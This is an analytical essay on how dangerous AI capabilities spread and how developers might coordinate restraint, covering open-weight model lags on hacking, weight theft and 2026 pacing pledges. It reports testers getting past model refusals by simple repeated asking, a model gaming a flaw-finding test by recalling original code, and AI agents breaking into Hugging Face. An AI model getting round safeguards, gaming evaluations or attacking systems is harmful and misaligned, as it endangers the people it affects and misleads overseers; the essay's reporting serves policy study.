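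A developer that wants to keep a capability scarce also has to guard more than the main idea. Cottier describes a "diffusion cascade", in which datasets, smaller models, software tools and details of method each make the next project easier, until someone can rebuild a withheld model. For example, NVIDIA released training code that developers used for several later models, including Meta's copy of GPT-3. Cottier therefore advised leading laboratories to talk privately with one another about the risks of publishing key methods, and to offer controlled access to large new datasets instead of releasing them.

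He also found some evidence that delaying publication slows the spread of powerful models. OpenAI probably held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind held back Gopher's for nine, both partly to postpone wide access to a powerful model. He thought both delays slowed the spread significantly, although he did not try to measure by how much. Such delays would help a strategist who needs a few extra months between the first dangerous model and the tenth, but they would not have kept T small for as long as a lasting restriction on training requires.

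### Many builders, or time to prepare?

*AGI in a vulnerable world* (Bergal, 2020) gives three conditions that would have to hold for a very large number of people to be able to build unsafe AGI before anyone could build safe AGI. First, safe AGI would have to be considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI. Second, either progress would have to depend more on software than on computing power, or both the computing power available to individuals would have to grow quickly and unsafe AGI would have to be a fairly direct extension of existing techniques. Third, organisations would have to be bad at keeping software secret, perhaps because their security was poor or because somebody was willing to extort it from researchers.

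She based this on what she saw in machine learning at the time, when large organisations made most of the progress but small teams soon reproduced their results with far fewer resources. That fits GPT-2 very well but GPT-3 less well, since computing power was the main obstacle to reproducing GPT-3 and only well-funded developers overcame it in the first two years. Her scenario could still come true after a longer delay, because improvements in software and chips keep lowering the price of a given capability.

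Readers on LessWrong raised a different objection, that a few people will be able to build AGI before many can, and one of those few probably will. Things would then get much better or much worse very quickly, so the later builders would hardly matter. Another reader replied that the first actors might hold back. If each actor able to build an unaligned AGI has only a 1% chance of doing so, because of laws or a shared understanding of the danger, it would take about a hundred such actors before one did. In the worked example, the chance that somebody builds one would then be 2% with two able actors, 7% with seven, 24% with 27 and 90% with 227. The number of later builders therefore matters if the first ones hold back.

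The first reader thought this too optimistic. A different commenter also doubted the 1% figure. They had talked to only two people who wanted to build AGI, and one of them claimed to be "prepared to walk over bodies" for it. Two people is a small sample, but the point holds more generally because, as T grows, it includes people whom nobody selected for caution.

Pilz and colleagues offer a more hopeful reason why the order of arrival matters. Large investors reach a dangerous capability first, which gives society time to prepare before others have it. In the example, the two leaders could have afforded X about eight months before the start of the table, when it cost $1 billion. The next five actors arrive ten months after that, the twenty after two and a half years, and the two hundred after more than four years. Society has the most time to prepare for misuse by individuals and small groups,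 and the least for misuse by hostile states and reckless companies, whose budgets are closest to the leaders'.

The leaders will lose some of that time. Developers may not notice everything a new model can do, and they sometimes discover a dangerous ability only after release. If the leaders in the example took six months to discover that their system was above X, they would have four months left before five more actors could train one. A leader that pauses to make its next system safer also gives its followers time to catch up, since prices keep falling in the meantime.

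The time before more groups can train a dangerous model is useful only if defenders can do something with it. For cyberattacks, leaders could use their better models to find and repair weaknesses before weaker models exploit them. Bergal was less sure that being first would help, and considered a second scenario in which someone builds a safe AGI first but it has no defensive advantage over the unsafe ones that follow. This may be the case in biology, where even a very good model of proteins might not find a cure for a poison or pathogen that a somewhat worse model had helped to design. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments screen orders for synthetic DNA and restrict laboratory equipment, because attackers need these as well as a model. These controls can work however many actors are able to train the model, but governments would have to put them in place before the next group can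 afford to train it.

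## Few actors able to run or release a dangerous system

Running a model takes much less skill and money than training one, if someone else provides the weights. Cottier estimated for Rethink Priorities that in late 2022 hundreds to thousands of people had the skill and money to run a model like GPT-3 on their own setup, although probably only companies with more than $10 million, and their partners, had trained one. Most of these people could run such a model because of two releases. Meta gave the weights of OPT-175B to approved researchers from May 2022, and the research collaboration BigScience then let anyone download a similar model, BLOOM. By late 2022, R, the set of actors able to run or release a system without permission, was far larger than T, the set able to train one.

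### Four ways to use someone else's model

The most common way to use someone else's model is to pay the developer for access. The developer keeps the weights and can cut off a customer who misuses the model, but it has to notice the misuse and recognise the customer if they return under another name. Customers can also rent an open-weight model from a hosting company. The host can cut them off too, but they can then go to another host or download the weights.

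Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can stop their use everywhere. The model's trained refusals remain, but they are weak. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused hacking tasks, but that testers overcame the refusals by asking a few more times. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026) used simple techniques to bypass the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, and report that the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models.

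Theft also takes the decision away from the developer, who may not know about it. By 2022 Cottier had not heard of any theft of a model like GPT-3, but this is weak evidence that none had happened, because a perfect theft leaves no sign. He thought stealing a leading model might become cheaper than building an equivalent for the most capable hackers, including states. In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, described five levels of security for model weights. The highest is meant to withstand the most determined operations of the most capable states, and they thought reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

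A spy who keeps stolen weights secret adds one actor to R, but a public leak can add thousands. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, any of whom could pass them on, and within about a week somebody had posted them on the message board 4chan.

The remaining way is imitation, usually called distillation, in which the imitator trains a model on another model's answers to many questions. In March 2023 researchers at Stanford spent less than $600 to make a chatbot called Alpaca by training a small LLaMA model on 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model. A developer can forbid this in its terms, limit how much each customer may ask and close suspicious accounts. But once the imitator has the answers, the developer has no control over the new model.

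Imitation is a cheap form of training, but it still requires a model to start from. It also copies only what appears in the original model's answers, and a model that refuses to write hacking tools will produce few examples of them. That might be why Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model, did poorly when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested its ability to exploit flaws in the Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation. If so, a model's refusals may slow the spread of a dangerous skill even when they don't slow the spread of general ability.

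### One copy or a large deployment

Some harms need only a few good answers, while others need millions. Cottier estimated the cost of several uses of a model like GPT-3, with 90% confidence intervals for the larger ones:

| Use | Computing cost | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million words from one copy of BLOOM, in 24 hours | $240 | One excellent computer science graduate, for three months |
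| The same number of words from GPT-3 through OpenAI's API | $4,000 | Almost no special skill |
| Text equal to 1% of all tweets, for a year | $160,000 ($88,000–260,000) | Ten developers and engineers |
| Coding help for a million programmers | $2 million ($260,000–8.4 million) | Twenty developers and engineers |
| Largest viable deployment | $2.6 million ($950,000–6.2 million) | Not estimated |

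The largest deployment costs about 11,000 times as much as running one copy for a day, but Cottier estimated that it costs only 20% as much as developing the model, with an interval of 10 to 68%. He concluded that people who want to limit the spread of AI should focus on development, where the barriers are higher, especially since whoever develops a model is also best placed to deploy it.

This is good advice as long as developers keep their weights private. After a release, a propagandist who wants to flood Twitter doesn't have to develop a model. They need only the $160,000 for computing, plus the roughly $250,000 that Cottier allowed for labour. Many governments and companies could afford that, but most individuals could not.

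The hardware to run a single copy has also become easier to get. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. Large-scale use no longer requires owning a data centre. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hosting company Fireworks processes more than 40 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. That is twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March 2026.

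### Models that compute for longer

BLOOM did about the same amount of computing for each word, however hard the question was. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in 2024, write out long chains of working before they answer. Agents built on them can also run programs, look at the results and try again for hours. They often do better with more computing, so whether a system is above the danger threshold X now depends on how much computing an actor pays for as well as on the weights.

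Suppose a model needs *c* dollars of computing for each attempt at a harmful task and succeeds with probability *q*. The expected cost of one success is c/q. A high *c* excludes people who have the weights but little money. But anyone with a bigger budget may be able to make up for a weaker model by letting it work longer or try more often, so R could grow among well-funded actors while it shrinks among poorly funded ones.

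AISI's tests show both how cheap an attempt can be and where extra computing stops helping. In one test, a model must carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, or roughly 75 million words. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Ten thousand full runs with GLM-5.2 would cost about $460,000.

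On average, GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until the eleventh step and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from seven months earlier and not at the frontier even then. If *q* is zero at some step, a low price per attempt doesn't help. AISI could not tell whether the models stalled because they lacked a particular hacking skill or because they were bad at sustaining a long plan. An attacker might get around either weakness by doing the hard step personally.

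Hacking also differs from propaganda because a successful attack can be reused many times. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Such an attack works on anyone who uses a vulnerable version to visit a malicious website. Someone who only wants the attack needs to run the model only briefly, so Cottier's multimillion-dollar deployment costs mostly don't apply.

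### Keeping the weights in few hands

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 needed the deployment claim to hold for only a few months. OpenAI published a version with 124 million parameters in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. It used the time to study misuse with outside researchers and built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time. But the Brown University students released their copy in the same week as OpenAI's August version, so for the last two and a half months OpenAI was withholding something people could already get elsewhere. When it published the full model, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

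With GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI kept the weights and sold access through an API. It wanted the revenue, and pointed out that few customers could have run such a large model themselves. It also argued that an API was safer because, unlike after an open release, it could change who had access if harmful uses appeared. This strategy had no planned end date, so it would work only if few others could run or release a similar model for as long as such a model was dangerous. Within two and a half years, a customer banned by OpenAI could run the open model BLOOM instead. GPT-3 wasn't dangerous enough for this to matter much, but a dangerous model would have had the same problem.

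Protecting model weights from theft depends on the same condition, because it achieves most when the protected model can do something that no downloadable model can. A company with perfect security could still lose this advantage if a competitor published an equally capable model, and so could a government that had put all its effort into protecting one company's servers.

Developers returned to restricted release in 2026, mainly because of hacking. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies and other defenders through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues describe the model as the first that could build sophisticated attacks from beginning to end on its own. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, initially to a limited number of customers who test systems by attacking them, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

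A developer that publishes its weights can still delay their release briefly. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced in August that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which permanently require organisations to register before using their most capable models for exploiting security flaws. Two weeks is enough to find some of the worst problems, but very few organisations could repair and update all their software in that time.

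### The strategy that wanted many holders

OpenAI began with nearly the opposite aim. In its December 2015 launch statement, it said that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". It planned to encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and to share any patents with the world. Its co-chairs, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, argued in interviews at the time that it would be safer for many people to have AI than for only a few. Altman expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor, much as good people, who are the majority, restrain the rest.

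In Yudkowsky's 2008 scheme, this is a majoritarian strategy, which works only if the majority can protect everyone from a few defectors. If it can, a larger R helps because it adds more defenders than attackers, but a larger R would add only danger if one misuse could cause a catastrophe before anyone responded. The launch statement did not specify which harms a majority could contain. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI already expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing.

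Bostrom's paper on openness, written soon after the launch, complicates this choice by separating kinds of openness and short-term from long-term effects. He thought more openness would mostly be good for society in the short term, since more people could use and improve the technology. Openness about safety methods and a developer's goals also seemed good in the long term. He worried more about openness of source code and science, because it could bring rivals closer together around the time advanced AI arrived, when a leader might need time for safety work. But openness also makes it harder for a small group to monopolise the benefits.

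He was weighing the danger of a close race against the danger of monopoly, and both concern who gets advanced AI first. Open weights add the danger that people who were never in the race will misuse a finished system. His advice still helps here, because a developer can get some of the benefits of openness without enlarging R by publishing its safety methods and goals but keeping its weights private.

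Open weights also help defenders directly. AISI notes that organisations can run open-weight models privately, adapt them and do safety research that requires access to the weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. This is the 2015 argument, and it may be right about cyberattacks.

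### How far behind open-weight models are

If closed models cross X first, open-weight ones will probably follow, and the deployment claim holds only until then. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, measured the delay on Epoch AI's general capabilities index from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, they took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

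"Not significantly better" is a lenient test. Edwards and Emberson recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If they had required a higher score outright, the delay would be six months, which is two months longer and a lot for a defender planning around this number.

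They also give two reasons why the true delay may be longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune more aggressively for the public ones, and closed developers do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* estimates that the gap is almost twice what public tests show, which would raise the four-month figure to nearly eight months. However, people who run private tests on Chinese models may use outside hosting companies to protect their data, and a poor host can make a model look worse than it is.

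AISI's July analysis put the delay for hacking at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The analysis used 70 short tasks and the simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. On the networks, GLM-5.2's delay was nearly seven months, but AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few networks and they have no active defenders.

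AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its hacking results. An open-weight model that is four months behind at hacking could be two years behind at biology, or level with the frontier. AISI adds that its figures do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It may also have slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it did not try to get the best possible performance from them.

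Later tests of open-weight models gave conflicting results, partly because they measured different stages of an attack. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 did better than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws, but worse at building attacks that exploit them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a vendor's test in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws planted in purpose-built web applications, more than any of the five closed models tested. Those five did not include the restricted models that OpenAI and Anthropic reserve for security work.

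The best closed models are still better at longer attacks. The testing company Vals compared DeepSeek with a restricted OpenAI model in two simulated company networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that the OpenAI model achieved 81% of the objectives overall and DeepSeek 73%. In the harder network, where the attacker had to move from one company into another, the OpenAI model achieved 27 of the 31 objectives and DeepSeek 21. DeepSeek cost $2 to $3 per attempt and the OpenAI model $17 to $46, so an attacker using DeepSeek could make several more attempts for the same money.

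Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) gives another reason to be careful with high scores for finding software flaws. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and found that GLM-5.3 had reconstructed parts of the original code from memory in about 80% of the successful runs it examined. A model can then find the planted flaw by comparing the two versions, which doesn't require skill at finding new flaws. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multistage attack scenarios, where memory is less likely to help, though this was still the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

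Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived" in attackers' hands, and gave GLM-5.3 as their example. That would be a delay of about five months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) places GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Both could be right if GLM-5.3 can build a complete attack, but less reliably than Mythos Preview or against fewer targets. In that case, whether the deployment claim had failed by September depends on how reliable a system must be to count as above X.

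### What defenders can do with the delay

Suppose defenders get a capable model *D* months before attackers do. They can protect a product in time if

f + r + u < D,

where *f* is the time it takes to find a flaw, *r* the time to repair it and *u* the time until users have installed the repair. With a delay of five months, a software company that needs one month for each step has two months to spare. A hospital that needs a year to update its equipment is seven months late even if finding and repairing the flaw takes no time at all.

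Restricted models have clearly shortened *f*. Fasano and colleagues credit Project Glasswing with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026 after getting access to Mythos Preview, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. However, Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the change partly to much better techniques for directing such models and filtering their results.

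A comparison with other companies also suggests a smaller effect. According to a summary that Mediafax quotes, one paper found that 13 large American companies with early access disclosed about 120% more flaws than 267 Chinese technology companies, which could not get the model, but only about 40% more than 26 large companies outside China. Anthropic chose the 13, so they may have been better prepared to use the model than the others.

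The harder problem is *u*, because once a repair is published, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw and work out how to attack anyone who has not updated. This used to require scarce experts. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview built working attacks from eight of 18 recent Firefox repairs on its own, and from eight of 21 repairs to the core of Windows, for which it did not have the source code. Ament and colleagues built their $1,000 attacks with a model that anyone can download. The attacks exploited flaws whose repairs Mozilla had published in Firefox's code but not yet sent to users, so even careful users could not protect themselves until the next update arrived.

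Restricting access also limits who can use the delay. The Vanguard USA reports that some security researchers object to the limits on OpenAI's programme for defenders, saying they are at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. A company that doesn't qualify for early access has to wait for its suppliers to fix their products, and may have nobody to check the software it wrote itself. Admitting more defenders would help such companies, but would also add people who could misuse the model or lose control of an account.

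Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, thinks many people exaggerated how much depended on the delay. He had argued that even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, this would have led to more attacks of the existing kinds, not a new level of danger. GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, and he saw little public evidence of greater harm. A wave of serious vulnerabilities then followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it. He notes that an attacker with a working Firefox exploit still has to set up a website and get people to visit it.

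If he is right, GLM-5.3 is above the threshold for expensive and disruptive attacks but below the threshold for catastrophe, and society can use its experience with those attacks to prepare for worse ones. Defenders will probably have better models than the public for as long as the closed developers stay ahead, so they can keep looking for flaws that next year's downloadable models will find. But GLM-5.3 will remain available, and it will still work against any hospital that has not installed this year's patches.

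## Few developers who could agree on restraint

Defenders would have more time if the leading developers agreed to slow down. Strategists hoped for such an agreement partly because so few developers would have to join it. But small numbers are not enough. An agreement that relies on consent also needs four other things:

- The members know who has to be in it, including anyone close behind them.
- Each member can see whether the others are complying.
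- Each can bear the cost of restraint.
- The members are far enough ahead of outsiders for their restraint to matter.

A simple calculation shows why the lead over outsiders is so important. Suppose the members hold back for *w* months and the nearest outsider is *L* months behind them. If the outsider carries on at its own speed, the first system above the danger threshold X arrives later by

min(w, L) months.

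A two-year pause delays X by only eight months if a developer outside the agreement is eight months behind its members, and that outsider then takes the lead. The delay could approach the full two years if the outsider depends on copying the members' models and methods, because it would have little new to copy during the pause.

### Grace's case for slowing down

In 2022 Katja Grace argued that people worried about AI had dismissed the idea of slowing it down without giving it much thought. They had spent years trying to design a superintelligence that would protect humanity, but considered coordinating a large number of people unrealistic. She pointed out that societies had slowed other valuable technologies because of concerns about safety or ethics, often without a treaty. She also guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI labs would achieve a decent slowdown, though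 she said she had little evidence. Her guess depends on those ten people being able to set the pace of AI development for everyone.

Grace doubted that AI developers were in a true arms race, in which building is always the better choice. She illustrated this with a game for two players. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. But if either builds, there is a chance *d* of a catastrophe that costs both players ten units instead. Her numbers give these average payoffs:

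| | Rival waits | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Build | 9 − 20d | −1 − 10d |
| Wait | 0 | −10 |

Grace assumed that *d* was 50%. At that value, building alone loses one unit on average, so a player should wait if the rival waits. If the rival builds, a player loses six units by building and ten by waiting, so each player does best by doing what the other does. With the same payoffs, players should always build if *d* is below 45% and never build if it is above 90%.

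Few AI developers put the risk as high as 45%. But ten units is a very small loss for a catastrophe, as Grace recognised. If the loss is a thousand units, the range in which each player wants to match the other starts at a risk of just under 1%. Many developers might then prefer to wait if they could see their rivals waiting. They would still want to build if they expected an outsider to do so, unless the outsider was too far behind to win.

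Some readers objected that restraint would mostly bind careful developers. Limits on computing for AGI research, for example, might apply to companies with safety teams but miss those that claimed to be making ordinary software. Holden Karnofsky discussed the same danger in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, which discloses that his wife was a co-founder of Anthropic. He imagined several top labs adopting a rough voluntary standard. Labs that refused would have a worse reputation and more trouble attracting staff and customers, and governments might later turn the standard into law. He saw a serious risk that less cautious developers would overtake the rest, but thought these pressures could slow the less cautious ones too.

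This is a reasonable answer for companies that recruit from the same pool of researchers and sell to the same customers. The pressures are much weaker on a developer in another country with its own customers, and they hardly affect someone who runs a downloaded model at home.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

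This resembles the mergers that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman recommended in "Racing to the Precipice". In their model, the value of a merger depends heavily on the number of teams. When nobody knows any team's capability, with µ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, merging three teams into two cuts the risk of disaster from 33% to zero, while merging five into four cuts it only from 60% to 50%.

OpenAI would have had to decide for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious and close to success, probably without seeing the rival's best systems. No other developer had promised to do the same. Giving up the race just when winning seemed possible would have been an enormous sacrifice. And if a third developer was a few months behind, OpenAI's withdrawal would have left that developer free to continue.

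OpenAI still relied on the promise some years later, when *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed the clause and the cap on shareholders' returns as ways of aligning the company's incentives with a good outcome. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, neither repeats the promise nor withdraws it. Altman wrote that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" before proceeding further. Euronews (2026) took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside, although the Charter was still on the company's website in June.

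The newer wording is much easier for a company to accept, because the company can collaborate without giving up its own project. The wording also sets no condition that would require OpenAI to act, so an outsider could not tell when OpenAI had failed to follow it.

### What companies signed in 2023 and 2024

Governments then tried to get promises from many developers at once. In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments at the White House to test models before release, share information about risks and protect unreleased weights. Nine more joined over the following year. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish the thresholds at which they would consider a model's risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Four others joined later.

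| Commitments | Companies | Some developers outside |
|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | 7, later 16 | xAI, Mistral and all Chinese developers |
| Seoul, 2024 | 16, later 20 | DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot |

The White House commitments required tests and disclosure, so a company could keep them all while developing as fast as it could. The Seoul commitments included a condition for stopping, but each company set its own thresholds, judged whether it had reached them, and faced no penalty for judging leniently.

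More developers signed the Seoul commitments than many strategists expected. Z.ai signed under its earlier name, Zhipu AI, and later published GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that other people have used to build attacks on Firefox. The release may not have broken Z.ai's promise, because the company could believe that the model's risks were tolerable even if a hospital or a rival developer thought they were intolerable.

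### Pledges that depend on rivals

Several companies have also written their own safety frameworks that specify what they will do as their models become more dangerous. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, requires more safeguards when models reach certain thresholds of capability and risk, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* explains.

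In the first version of that policy, from September 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause training if its ability to build more capable models advanced faster than its safety procedures. The policy allowed looser restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent. Otherwise, the pledge applied regardless of what other companies did.

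Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, no longer contained that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company instead put more emphasis on publishing its risk assessments and describing the safeguards the whole industry would need. OpenAI had already made its own framework conditional in April 2025, saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

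There is a good argument for such conditions. By the formula above, a company that pauses alone with a rival three weeks behind delays the first dangerous system by at most three weeks and loses its influence over what happens next. Anthropic could reasonably doubt that the delay is worth that loss.

A company's pledge to pause only if it has a significant lead cannot slow a close race. If Anthropic and OpenAI had both followed that rule in August 2026, when they were about three weeks apart on Epoch AI's index, neither would have had to stop. A pledge to pause if the other company pauses would be more useful, because two companies that made it could both slow down without either falling behind. Each would need a way to check that the other had paused.

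### The calls of 2026

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published detailed views within five weeks, and that their diagnoses and remedies were similar. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said everyone at the frontier now agreed that third parties should test AI systems.

Employees went further the same month in a public letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to control the resulting systems, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that progress. They wrote that competitive pressure kept each company and country from slowing alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow everyone together. One copy of the letter lists 1,171 signatories, and the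 Institute for Progress, a think tank, later gave the number as more than 1,300. Of the 20 signatories the page displays first, eight work for Anthropic, four for OpenAI or its foundation, four for Google, three for Meta and one for Thinking Machines.

The signatories wanted the ability to slow down, which is a weaker demand than a slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause". The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so the letter was more than a protest by junior staff.

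Amodei asked for an actual slowdown in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of advanced AI. Now an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

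1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Amodei said that some forms of coordination among companies were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to limit output, even if the purpose is safety.

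Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would adopt the same kind of evaluators. Elon Musk replied that "Dario is right". But Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes that neither man fully endorsed the plan. Musk also said that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them might protect the public from misuse for a while, but it would not prevent accidents inside a company or keep AI systems from speeding up AI research.

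On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Like the pledge about evaluators, these measures make a company easier to check but do not require it to delay training its next model.

### What followed from October

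On 30 November, Amodei (2026) reported in his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. The company had also delayed pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller-scale research continued, which would make up for some of the lost time.

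Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period before a new frontier model can help develop its successors, with an exception for safety work. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that this is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. The difference gives some idea of how much restraint Anthropic thinks it can exercise alone, although a company may also have better reasons for starting with a short wait.

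OpenAI had also paused, but at a different time. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models. They said the pause had a "real competitive cost" and that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards. They wanted developers to agree on limits to how far AI could surpass people, and to show they had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the proposal built on a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had called for shared measures of progress.

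OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, with lower numbers being better. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* reports that OpenAI will publish its own perplexity over time, despite the commercial sensitivity. For a shared limit, developers would also have to test their models on the same unseen text and correct for the different ways in which models divide text into pieces, and someone would have to check that no company had left out its best model. Altman called the limits "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

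Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of Loss of Control") says that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI had continued to release frontier models while saying they meant to moderate the pace, not stop. By early December, no group of developers had announced a joint limit on training.

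### A quick agreement with few members

The events of 2026 support the idea that a few firms can act together quickly. Altman matched the promise about evaluators within days, and the accord followed less than three weeks after Amodei's essay. Anthropic and OpenAI each delayed important work even though the other was close behind, so competition did not rule out all voluntary restraint.

Amodei attributes some of this to what he calls a "race to the top". When Anthropic recruits someone who liked one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down about it. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages. This is close to the process Karnofsky imagined, and it works best among rivals in the same labour market.

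But the companies agreed most readily on the least demanding part of the plan. A company that admits evaluators gives up some privacy and staff time, while one that delays a model may lose customers and fall behind its rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic also decided separately to delay. OpenAI paused in September and Anthropic in November, so each gave its rivals a chance to catch up, and neither had a promise from Google to wait.

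Investors may be more tolerant of delay than developers feared. Anthropic's share price rose on the day it announced the six-week delay, less than two weeks after the company listed its shares on 19 November. But a single day's price is weak evidence, and six weeks is much shorter than the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain.

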